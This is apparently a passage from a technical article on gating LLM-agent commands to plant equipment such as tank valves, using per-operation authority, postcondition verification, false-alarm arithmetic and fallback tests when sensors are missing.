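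*A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory system for trapped-ion experiments that defines, for each operation, what the agent may decide and what a human must authorise. Dividing authority by operation suits a plant better than a single permission to "control the tank", because closing the drain and disabling the high-level alarm carry very different risks.

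The tutorial by Vyas and colleagues takes a middle position. It states that the model "never holds execution authority", because a validator must approve every proposal and conventional controllers keep the low-level control. But an approved proposal can be carried out without human involvement. An opponent of direct control could fairly call that write access with a good filter, and the validator's checks are reliable only if the state it reads is accurate.

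A change also needs verification when the agent has no write access and can only recommend it. If an agent recommends closing the drain and an operator clicks the button, the grit is still in the valve. The operator may check the drain flow or trust the switch, as the agent did. A strict verifier could therefore make some automated orders safer than the same orders given by hand, although none of these studies compares the two.

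Letting an AI agent issue commands within set limits seems defensible when the result can be tested, there is a safe response if the result is unknown, and separate interlocks protect against the worst outcome. Opening a feed valve to a water tank could qualify. Bypassing a trip, changing an interlock or choosing how to respond to an emergency should stay with people and conventional safety systems.

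### Delay, cost and false alarms

Most of the delay in the sequence comes from the equipment. The drain valve takes 30 seconds to close with or without verification, and the flow test finishes half a minute later. A delay of about a minute hardly matters for a fill that takes 51 minutes. Waiting for an operator's approval can take much longer, especially at night, and operators who get too many orders may start approving them without reading them. It is better to require approval only for the few orders that deserve attention.

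In an emergency, the sequence should not delay a move to a safe state. If the tank is about to overflow, the PLC should stop the pump at once and verify the result afterwards. A language model that needs half a minute to respond is too slow to help with that first action.

The larger burden is engineering, because someone has to write a postcondition for every order the agent may give. Mansoor and colleagues note that software can't infer one from the command alone, and the tutorial calls building the plant's knowledge map the largest cost of deployment. A plant can limit the work by reusing one template for all similar valves and by giving the agent only a short list of well-tested orders, which is more useful than untested access to hundreds of data points.

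False alarms can outnumber real failures. Suppose an agent gives 50 orders a day, the equipment fails to carry out 0.2% of them, and the verifier wrongly reports a failure for 1% of the rest. A real failure then occurs about every ten days and a false alarm about every two, so five in six alarms are false even if the verifier catches every failure. CISA asks owners to compare false positives with the base rate of true positives in this way.

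Taking a second reading after a minute removes false contradictions caused by a brief disturbance, but not those caused by a drifting meter. Loosening the threshold to allow for drift would also let a partly open valve pass the check. How many false contradictions operators will tolerate depends on how much harm a hold does. Pausing a tank fill for five minutes does little harm, while pausing a chemical batch halfway may ruin it. If operators can override the verifier, each override should expire and appear in the record, like any other bypass.

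### Equipment with no second sensor

Many valves have one position switch and no flow meter nearby, and some have no sensor at all. In these cases, the verifier can sometimes use a slower process test. If the drain has no meter, for example, it could close the valve and run the 10-minute water balance described earlier, which can detect a loss of 3 cubic metres an hour. This adds about nine minutes to each fill, and the plant can compare that delay with the price of installing a meter.

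People and portable instruments can also provide evidence. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output with alternative sensors, such as human senses, vibration or temperature sensors and voltage readings. A worker can hear water in a pipe or feel a pump running, and a clamp-on meter can measure flow without cutting the pipe. The worker should report what they observed, such as "water running from the drain", and let the verifier draw the conclusion.

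If no test is practical, the verifier has to return "unknown" every time. The agent may then be allowed to issue the command only if the plant stays safe whether or not the equipment responds. If a tank is empty and its vent has no sensor, opening the vent might meet that condition. Filling the tank afterwards would not, because that relies on the vent being open, so a person has to check the vent first.
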